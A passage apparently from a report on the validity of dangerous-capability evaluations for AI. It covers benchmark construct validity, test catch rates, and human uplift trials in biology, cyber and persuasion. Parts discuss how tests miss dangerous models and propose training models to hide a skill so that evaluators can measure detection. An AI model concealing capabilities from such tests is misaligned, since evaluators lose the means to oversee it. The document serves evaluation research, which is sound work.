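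The alternative is to build harder tests, and AISI is developing ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to estimate in advance how long a set of tests will remain useful, and to include tasks at the threshold and within some margin on either side of it. Tasks below the threshold give warning that a model is getting close. Tasks above it are needed to measure how far past it a model has gone. These take longest to build, because someone has to design an attack that the best current models can't complete and then find experts who can.

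## Measurement studies of the tests

Suppose evaluators give a model plenty of tokens and attempts, find no sign of faulty tools in the transcripts, and report that it solved 30 of 40 exercises in finding security holes. Another team repeats the test and gets nearly the same score. The developer then announces that the model is good at vulnerability discovery, meaning it can find unknown flaws in real software. The matching scores don't establish this, because both teams may have precisely measured something else, such as how well the model recognises the kinds of flaw that people plant in exercises.

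Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They call such an inferred quality a construct, and a test's construct validity is how well it measures the construct it is meant to measure. Several teams have examined the construct validity of AI benchmarks and found it weak in many of them.

### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains that the committee had to distinguish four types of validity. Predictive and concurrent validity both depend on a criterion, which is an independent measure of what the investigator cares about. For example, an employer might give applicants a typing test, record how fast they type at work,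 and calculate the correlation between the two. The validity is predictive if the employer records their speed at work months after the test, and concurrent if the employer records it at about the same time. A test has content validity if its questions represent the whole subject.

Construct validity applies to qualities that have no adequate criterion. Smith's review *On construct validity* describes Cronbach and Meehl's central idea as theory testing. A theory of vulnerability discovery might predict that a model with a higher score will find more flaws in unfamiliar code, and that a hint about where to look will help a weak model more than a strong one. If such predictions keep failing, the theory or the test is flawed.

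*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) applies the idea of validity to the claims people base on test scores rather than to the test itself. Under this approach, anyone who makes such a claim should write out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the test answers to the claim, then check whether they are complete and plausible. This is very close to a safety case. It also means that a hacking test can be valid for one claim and not for another. A score of 12 out of 40 may be good evidence that a model is better than its predecessor at the test's exercises, but poor evidence that a data analyst couldn't use the model to find a vulnerability in a power plant's software.

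### Four checks on a hacking exercise

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. The table shows how the four most relevant apply to exercises used as proxies for real vulnerability discovery.

| Check | Question | Evidence in favour of the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Content coverage | Do the tasks cover the important parts of the ability? | They include deciding where to look in a large program and recognising which faults an attacker could use |
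| Convergence | Do the scores agree with other measures of the same ability? | Models that do well also do well on other discovery tests |
| Discrimination | Do the scores agree less with measures of other abilities? | The models come out in a different order on a test of ordinary programming |
| Prediction | Do the scores forecast results outside the test? | Models with higher scores later find more new flaws in the same real programs |

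Exercises often fall short on content coverage because they were designed for something else. In an example from Bean and colleagues, some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a competition that bans calculators and so chooses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Many capture-the-flag exercises likewise come from contests that people have to finish in a day or two. A model might excel at searching small programs but lose track in one with a million lines. It might also do better in the large program than its exercise results suggest, because it doesn't get bored.

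Evaluators have to judge convergence and discrimination together. Suppose they rank 20 models on the exercises, a second discovery test and ordinary programming. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. If the exercises correlate at 0.8 with the other discovery test and at 0.9 with programming, they may mostly measure programming ability.

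This may not matter much for forecasting risk, because a general test that predicts real discoveries is still useful. It matters more when someone changes one ability and leaves the rest alone. If a developer removes hacking material from the training data, a test of general programming will hardly show whether that worked. The same test could give a low score to a small model trained only to find security holes.

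Of the ways to check a test, the closest to risk is to see whether its scores predict how many flaws models find in real software. Evaluators could record each model's score at release, then have all the models search the same fifty open-source programs and count the new flaws that the programs' maintainers confirm. This count is a better criterion than the number of flaws the public finds with each model, which also depends on how many people use the model and how hard they look. Even if the scores predicted perfectly what models find on their own, they might not show how much the models help a person. Measuring that requires experiments with people.

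### The right question in the wrong conditions

A test can measure the right ability and still give a misleading result for real attackers, targets and conditions. That is a failure of external validity. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a formal way to separate it from a failure of construct validity. Their subject is research on how to train models, where a full-scale experiment costs too much and researchers use cheaper substitutes. They write the effect of a change as

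τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here *a* is the change (such as adding mathematical texts to the training data), *y* is the outcome, and *ψ* is the training recipe. The effect is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it.

Uplift has the same structure, so the notation also works for danger tests, although König and colleagues don't use it that way. Let *a* stand for giving the data analyst an AI system, *y* for whether the analyst gets into the plant's network, and *ψ* for the real circumstances, in which the analyst is motivated and the plant is defended.

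| What evaluators replace | What has to be true | Type of validity |
|---|---|---|
| The circumstances: volunteers attack a simulated plant (ψ′) | τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′) | External |
| The outcome: evaluators count exercises solved instead of break-ins (y′) | τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ) | Construct |
| The change: the analyst gets an older version of the AI system (a′) | τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a′, y; ψ) | Construct |

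Suppose the AI system raises the volunteers' chance of breaking into the simulated plant from 10% to 30%, but staff at a real plant would stop half of the intruders in both groups. The real effect would then be 10 percentage points instead of 20. Evaluators could improve this test by adding defenders, because it already measures break-ins. If they had counted solved exercises instead, the test still wouldn't measure break-ins, even with defenders or more volunteers.

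In practice, the line between the two types can be blurry, as König and colleagues acknowledge. Their equalities are also stricter than necessary for a safety argument. A developer who wants to show that uplift is low can tolerate a test that exaggerates it, as long as the real effect is no larger than the measured one.

König and colleagues also point out that experiments on small models can't by themselves show that their results hold for large ones, so someone has to run at least a few experiments at full scale. This is a more serious problem for danger tests. In the power plant example, the full-scale experiment would be a real attack, which nobody may carry out. Evaluators can make the simulation more realistic, but they can't compare it with a real attack to check whether it is realistic enough.

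### How often benchmark builders check

Many benchmark builders skip checks they could do. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, most of them from 2018 to 2024. They narrowed these down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts coded them.

Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. About 35% compared the results with another benchmark for a similar ability, and 31% with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately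 (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also describe academic benchmarks, and government institutes may check their unpublished tests either more or less carefully.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, such as tests for toxic language, social bias and compliance with harmful requests. They found that 81% cover only known risks defined in advance. Another 33 benchmarks look for new forms of already understood risks, and only two look for unforeseen risks.

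The 81% figure is less damning than it sounds, because any test derived from a risk model has to define its risk in advance. A hacking exercise, for example, would be in the same group. Harm comes when readers take a good score as evidence of general safety, and only 34% of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

The widespread use of pass or fail rates seems a more serious fault. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks use such a rate as their main or only measure. Two models that each comply with 5 of 100 harmful requests both have a failure rate of 5%, even if one writes five insulting emails and the other writes five working pieces of ransomware. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels on principled grounds. The rate also doesn't account for how common the requests are. When Yu and colleagues combined failure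 rates with estimates of how often such requests occur in real use, systems with similar scores differed about tenfold in implied risk.

They also describe how safety benchmarks lose validity along a chain of proxies. A benchmark builder starts with an abstract idea such as "safe against cyber misuse" and replaces it with a set of scenarios. The model's written replies then stand for what it would do in those scenarios, and a number stands for the replies. That number may have no fixed relation to harm. For instance, halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to its users.

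The losses can add up quickly even when no single link looks weak. Suppose a chain has three links, each with a correlation of 0.8, and each link depends only on the one before it. The correlation between the two ends is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so the final score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in what the builder set out to measure.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 popular benchmarks for faults, as an engineer would. They listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people who use it to make decisions, along with 196 remedies. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can gradually tune a model to it, so the benchmark's builder might limit the number of runs. All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of five areas, such as correctness or how long the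 benchmark stays useful. The researchers assumed that every fault will occur unless public documents describe a remedy, so a sound but poorly documented benchmark scores badly. A high score doesn't establish that anyone has compared the benchmark with reality.

### When tests of the same thing disagree

Reviews like these show which checks the authors reported. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) carried out two of the checks themselves in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for aspects of safety such as refusal and bias. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

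Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly with each other. Model rankings on reasoning tests, by contrast, often agreed as closely with rankings on tests of other capabilities as with each other. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more than benchmarks with the same subject.

BBQ, a widely used set of questions designed to reveal social bias, seems to be mislabeled as a bias test. Its accuracy score ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark companies publish results for when they release a model. A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model has mainly become better at reasoning.

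Two tests of "refusal" may agree only weakly because they define refusal differently, even if both are sound, or because one of them is faulty. We can't tell which from the correlation alone. Desai and colleagues also left out every benchmark that needs more than a single exchange with the model, including the long hacking tests, so their results don't show whether those tests have the same problems.

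*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and judges whether each is safe or unsafe. The main measure is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds) and precision (the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right).

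A program that answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, finds all the unsafe records. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, 52.7% of its verdicts are right. Its F1 is

2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

The program's F1 score is higher than those of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Statisticians already knew that F1 has this weakness. If accuracy is instead calculated separately for safe and unsafe records and then averaged, the program scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

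AgentHarm, another of the four, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and the safety score is the share it doesn't complete. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on graduate-level science questions, had the highest safety score of 18 models. An agent that refuses a harmful task can get the same score as one that tries but lacks the skill to finish. This distinction matters a great deal if the developer expects the next version to behave as safely, though it may not matter for a decision about today's model.

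The three benchmarks that most models completed rank the same 18 models differently. Wang and colleagues don't think this proves that any of the benchmarks is invalid, because each tests different behaviour. They expected AgentHarm to agree with a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, and found much better agreement there, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

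Wang and colleagues also got a misleading result at first from a small sample. With seven models, the correlation between safety on AgentHarm and skill at recognising safe records on R-Judge was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, it was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. An evaluator who compares two hacking tests on a handful of models could easily find a high correlation by chance and conclude that the tests measure the same ability.

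### Do methods made for people suit AI models?

Psychologists developed these statistical methods for people, and there are good reasons to doubt that they work for AI models. One is that large models tend to do better than small ones at nearly everything, so hacking scores may correlate strongly with scores for translating French even if the two skills have nothing else in common. Psychologists often look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why people who do well on some tests also do well on others. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Kearns (2025) argues that when researchers apply this technique to language models, the "ability" they find is often little more than the number of parameters.

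Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores, allowing for some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this statistical model fitted the data better than the standard psychological method. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than a method from computer science. But it requires the size of each AI model, and König and colleagues note that companies routinely keep this secret for their proprietary models. These include many of the models that evaluators worry about most.

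Another difference is that small changes in wording can have large effects on models. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted models' scores drastically. A teacher can usually assume that a pupil who solves a problem about Anna's apples can solve it about Ben's, but evaluators can't assume this of a model. They can test it with little effort, for example by renaming the variables in a hacking exercise and running it again.

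AI models also make a poor sample because two models from the same developer may share most of their training data, so they are not independent. In Wang and colleagues' study, removing one developer's models changed the near-zero correlation to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer.

These objections are convincing against some of the statistics, particularly correlations across a few models of very different sizes, but they weaken the idea of validity much less. We can examine whether the exercises cover the work of finding real flaws, and check whether scores predict later discoveries, without assuming that models have minds like ours. If anything, the differences are a reason to ask for more evidence. When a person passes a test, we know from long experience with other people what else that person can probably do, and we have less experience of this kind with models.

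### A test as a detector

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care less about which ability a test measures than about how often it would miss a dangerous model. The developer can then judge the test like a medical screening test, by its catch rate (the share of dangerous models it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless models it flags).

Suppose the developer thinks, before testing, that a new model has a 10% chance of having a certain dangerous capability, and that the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such models.

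| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Dangerous models missed | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless models flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Harmless models cleared | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 20 ÷ 875 = 2.3% | 60 ÷ 915 = 6.6% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 80 ÷ 125 = 64% | 40 ÷ 85 = 47% |

A clean result from the better test reduces the developer's original worry by more than three quarters, while one from the weaker test reduces it by about a third. Readers could not tell the two reports apart, because each would include only the finding that the model showed no sign of the capability.

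The false-alarm rate hardly affects how reassuring a clean result is. If it were 20% instead of 5%, the chance that the model is dangerous despite a clean result would rise only from 2.3% to 2.7%. The starting probability matters much more. If the developer begins with a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, a clean result leaves a 17% chance with the better test and 39% with the weaker one. A clean result on the same test therefore becomes less reassuring as models improve.

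A second test helps only if it misses different models. Two independent tests that each catch 40% would reduce the 10% to 4.2% if both results were clean. If both tests fail for the same reason, as two lines of argument in a safety case can, the figure stays at 6.6%.

The catch rate also depends on how dangerous the AI model is. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes this relationship mathematically. It puts danger on a single scale and assumes that evaluators report the highest level that any test reveals, with no false alarms. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* per unit of the scale, and an AI model is *d* units past a threshold, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−kd).

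In one illustration by Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With a detection rate of 0.5, evaluators have a 39% chance of noticing that a model at level 6 has crossed the threshold, and a 92% chance for a model at level 10. If they build few tests for levels above 6, which lowers the detection rate there to 0.1, they have about a 40% chance of missing the crossing even at level 10. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the level of current models and tests for greater dangers. Gekker and colleagues similarly advise including tasks on both sides of a threshold.

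The illustration shows why a single catch rate can mislead. The test is most likely to miss a model that has only just become dangerous, which is the kind evaluators most want to catch. Using a single scale is a large simplification, though, because a model can be excellent at one step of an attack and hopeless at the next.

### Why the catch rate is hardly ever known

To measure a test's catch rate, evaluators need models that they know to be dangerous from evidence other than the test. In the argument about failed exercises, the 80% catch rate for the 100 imaginary systems depended on the assumption that somebody knew whether each one was dangerous. When the risk is an engineered epidemic, final proof that a model is dangerous would require the epidemic to happen.

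Cyber evaluators are better off because they can confirm that a model has found a new flaw in real software, but they still have few independent cases. If a test flagged four out of five models known to be dangerous, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from 28% to over 99%. In the example with a 10% starting probability, the probability that a model is dangerous after a clean result could then be anywhere from under 0.1% to almost 8%.

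Bova and colleagues concluded that detection rates are difficult to infer from published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. These organisations mostly report how many tasks a model completed or how often it misbehaved. A detection rate is the proportion of dangerous models that a test catches, so it can't be worked out from one model's score, even a very precise one.

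A test's track record can also make it look better than it is, because people investigate flagged models more closely than cleared ones. Suppose a test flags 40 of 100 dangerous models. Investigators confirm all 40 but discover only 10 of the 60 that the test missed. Their records then contain 50 dangerous models, 40 of them flagged, so the test appears to catch 80% of dangerous models when it actually catches 40%.

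Evaluators could instead create known cases by training a model in a harmless skill, teaching it to hide that skill, and checking whether colleagues who haven't been told about the skill can find it. They could create as many cases as the budget allows and measure how often the skills are found, but the result would apply only to skills hidden on purpose. A skill that a model picks up unnoticed in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find, and evaluators would need known cases of that kind to tell which.

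## Experiments with people

A test of an AI system alone can overstate or understate what the data analyst could do with it. The analyst has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice, but may also have information the AI system lacks, such as how the plant's staff work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found examples of both. Novices answered biology questions and did biology tasks on a computer, with either several language models from mid-2025 or only the internet. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49%, but novices who used them scored 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model alone scored 21% and novices with AI scored 28%. The exam result is less certain because a few participants found questions from the exam posted online.

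### Three conditions and a ratio

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommend that an uplift experiment have at least three conditions:

- *Human alone.* People do the task with search engines and other ordinary tools.
- *AI alone.* The AI system does the same task by itself.
- *Human with AI.* People do the task with the AI system, through the interface they would have in real life.

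They measure uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of human with AI) ÷ (performance of human alone)

A value of 1 means the AI system made no difference. Dividing instead by the better of the two solo scores gives a "synergy" ratio, S, which shows whether the person adds anything.

One of Zhang and colleagues' tests, on the biology of human pathogens, has results for all three conditions. Novices scored 10.4% alone and 41.3% with AI, and the models alone averaged 41.1%, so U is about 4.0 and S about 1.0. An evaluator who tested only the models and used their score to predict the novices' assisted score would have been almost exactly right. On the molecular biology test, where S was about 0.5, the same method would have been off by about a factor of two.

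Vaccaro and colleagues argue that U allows comparisons between tasks because it has no units, which seems too optimistic. If U is 2 for the share of people who complete an attack, twice as many attacks succeed. If U is 2 for points on a written plan, the average plan may have improved from 20 to 40 points out of 100 and still be useless. An increase from 80 to 95 points gives a U of only 1.2, but the extra points could come from adding the one step that was missing. Only the ratio of success rates can be used directly in a risk model that multiplies probabilities.

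The ratio also breaks down when nobody succeeds unaided, because the denominator is then zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the AI system lets people do something they previously couldn't, and they recommend the highest level of scrutiny. That is sensible if the true baseline is zero, but a small experiment can't establish this. Suppose 1 in 100 novices could do the task unaided. There is then a 47% chance that nobody in an unaided group of 76 succeeds, in which case a single success in the AI group would make U infinite.

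### How many people are enough

In most behavioural research, a false alarm is at least as serious as a missed effect. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift experiments to prioritise avoiding missed effects, because overlooking a model that makes a catastrophe possible is worse than investigating a harmless one. They recommend a statistical power of at least 95%, where power is the chance of detecting uplift of a given size if it exists.

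The number of participants needed depends on the smallest uplift that would matter. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example. If 6.6% of people succeed unaided, about 47 people per group are enough to detect a fivefold increase with 95% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% significance level. Detecting a doubling takes about 440 per group. A limit of five seems lenient for the most serious harms, because doubling the success rate of an attack already doubles the expected damage.

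They also object to reports that an experiment found "no significant difference", since a tiny experiment will nearly always find none. They recommend equivalence tests instead. In these, the evaluators decide in advance how much uplift would be tolerable, and may claim that there is no important uplift only if the data rule out anything larger. An experiment with too few people then fails to support the claim of safety, though it would seem to support it under the ordinary test.

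### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, run in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use both the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

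Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. Three of the five tasks formed the "core sequence": growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together these tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

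| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

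The organisers had chosen to judge the trial by whether people completed the core sequence, which was its primary endpoint. Only nine people did, four with AI and five without. AI gave no detectable help on this endpoint.

The AI group appears to have done better on other measures. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Across all participants, the AI group succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

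After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. They used it to estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The primary endpoint's interval happens to have the same upper end.) The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%.

The positive findings should be treated somewhat cautiously. With this many outcomes, one or two would probably favour AI by chance, and nobody had planned the pooled analysis in advance. But the findings mostly point the same way, and a safety evaluator should be slow to dismiss them. AI probably helped a little with the individual tasks, but the trial couldn't show whether this led to more people finishing.

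The right endpoint depends on the risk model. For a lone attacker with eight weeks, it is completing the sequence. If the attacker has two years, or belongs to a group that can divide up the work, getting further through each task may matter more. The statistical model that produced the typical-task figure also directly estimated the uplift for the whole sequence, at only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the typical-task figure to cover the three core tasks would therefore be a mistake, since it would give an uplift of about 2.9.

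### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

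Because so few people finished, the trial had much less statistical power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completion, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

The trial was still large enough to detect a fivefold increase, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give. The interval for the core sequence ends at 2.62, so the trial would have passed an equivalence test if the organisers had declared in advance that anything below fivefold was tolerable, but failed if they had set the limit at twofold. Whether the nine successes support a claim of safety or leave it unproven therefore depends on how much uplift is considered tolerable.

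The trial also left out parts of a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. The virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

### The same models on written tests

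The models in the trial had done very well on biology benchmarks. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to a METR post by one of the trial's organisers. Anyone who took that score as a measure of what a novice could do with o3 would have expected a much larger effect than the trial found.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, with models of the same generation, novices scored 5% on a virology benchmark with the internet and 28% with AI, while experts with the internet scored 22%. So the novices could get expert-level answers out of the models, at least on a written test. This suggests that much of the shortfall in the laboratory has another cause, although the two studies used different people and tasks.

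Hong and colleagues found several possible causes:

- The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and novices may not recognise a wrong answer.
- Some skills, such as judging whether cells look healthy, are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.
- People may not have used the models well. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

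Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate across all eight benchmarks (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so U is roughly 3.5. The same ten people did the six written and multiple-choice benchmarks, so the result is also less broad than eight benchmarks suggest.

On one benchmark, a virus design task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed most of AI's advantage, since participants no longer had to find the relevant literature. If so, uplift on such tasks depends heavily on what the group without AI gets to read.

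### Developers' trials and newer models

AI developers have run their own trials, mostly of planning. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the published results, along with one from RAND.

| Organisation and task | Model | U |
|---|---|---|
| RAND: plan a biological attack | Not named | 0.94 |
| OpenAI: research tasks for creating a biological threat | Not named | 1.15 |
| Anthropic: draft plans to acquire a bioweapon | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.5 |
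| The same | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 |
| The same | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic: reconstruct a virus | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.32 |
| The same | Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 |

Of the first five results, only the one for Opus 4 was statistically significant. Within each of Anthropic's tasks, the ratio rises with newer or more capable models, but the absolute values are unstable. For acquisition plans, an earlier trial reported in the document that accompanied Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1, while the later trial gave 1.5. The two trials were similar and apparently tested the same model, so if a developer had set its limit at 2, the model would have been above it in the earlier trial and below it in the later one.

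Laboratory trials before Hong and colleagues' were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with five people in each group, where the trend favoured AI. Groups of five provide very little evidence. Even if four of five people succeeded with AI and only one of five without it, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 10% of the time.

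For models released in 2026, there is far less evidence about biology. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection compared its own model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing model, and graded the plans on 14 points without any laboratory work. It concluded that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift", given the small sample and one extreme result. That conclusion doesn't follow, because comparing the two models can show whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, but not whether either helps more than the internet. The small sample is also a reason to be unsure about uplift, not to rule it out. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

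*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Separate measurements would make the contrast between Zhang's and Hong's results much easier to interpret. The review also recommends reporting results separately for different kinds of user, since a state's scientists may gain less than other users in relative terms but be able to do much more with a small improvement.

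Cyber uplift has been studied less than one might expect, given how easily people can attempt hacking exercises. Vaccaro and colleagues list only one trial of it, in which 62 volunteers at Meta tried a hacking challenge and AI made no significant difference. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares the results of a novice with an AI agent to those of people who attempted a national hacking challenge. This comparison is useful for education, but uplift also depends on how the novice would have done without the agent.

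### Persuasion and real money

Researchers who study persuasion can run experiments that are much closer to the actual risk, because they can try to persuade volunteers to do something harmless and count how many do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the last one, people chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

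The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The 95% interval for the difference between the two increases was 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The experiment measured actual donations, so nobody has to infer behaviour from a score.

Measuring the behaviour was worthwhile because attitudes, though a convenient proxy, could have been misleading even in research on persuasion. The other three experiments measured changes in political attitudes, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated.

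The experiment still differs from fraud, because the donors were paid survey participants giving away part of a small bonus, whereas a fraudster wants people's savings. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted the donors again about four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect on a new donation decision. The effect on attitudes shrank from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading matters less for fraud, which needs to work only once, than for an attempt to swing an election months away.

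The experiments compared humans alone with AI alone, so they don't give an uplift ratio. For many risk models this hardly matters, since a criminal can let the AI system hold the conversation. The closest to a human-with-AI condition was a group of 43 elite debaters who spent about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI system that had beaten them. Their effect on attitudes rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

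Hackenburg and colleagues also made the AI system write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It then had no detectable advantage over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This null result is informative because the interval excludes the 4.1-point advantage that the unrestricted system had. A risk model for fraud by text message should therefore specify whether the victim would read long replies.

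The results could also help with the phishing scenarios in the nine-scenario study, for which the SaferAI team found no suitable benchmark. A test of whether people hand over a little money seems a better indicator of skill at fraud than cryptography puzzles, though it wouldn't measure how well an AI system can impersonate a colleague or a bank.

### People as the pass mark

Evaluators also use human scores to set thresholds for AI systems tested alone. In Goemans and colleagues' template, for example, the threshold is the score a cybersecurity apprentice would get. Such baselines are slow to collect. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can use biology software and laboratory robots, collected 175 hours of results from human experts.

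The level of the pass mark depends on who takes the test and under what conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several groups on the same kind of task:

| Human persuaders | AI's advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

AI beat all four groups, so the choice of group didn't affect the verdict. For a model more able than a random volunteer but less able than a debater, the choice would determine whether it passed.

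Time limits matter too. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI beat experts on three of four benchmarks. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time, so the novices may have outperformed only experts who were rushed. An official who takes the result to mean that a novice with AI can replace an expert would overestimate the danger.

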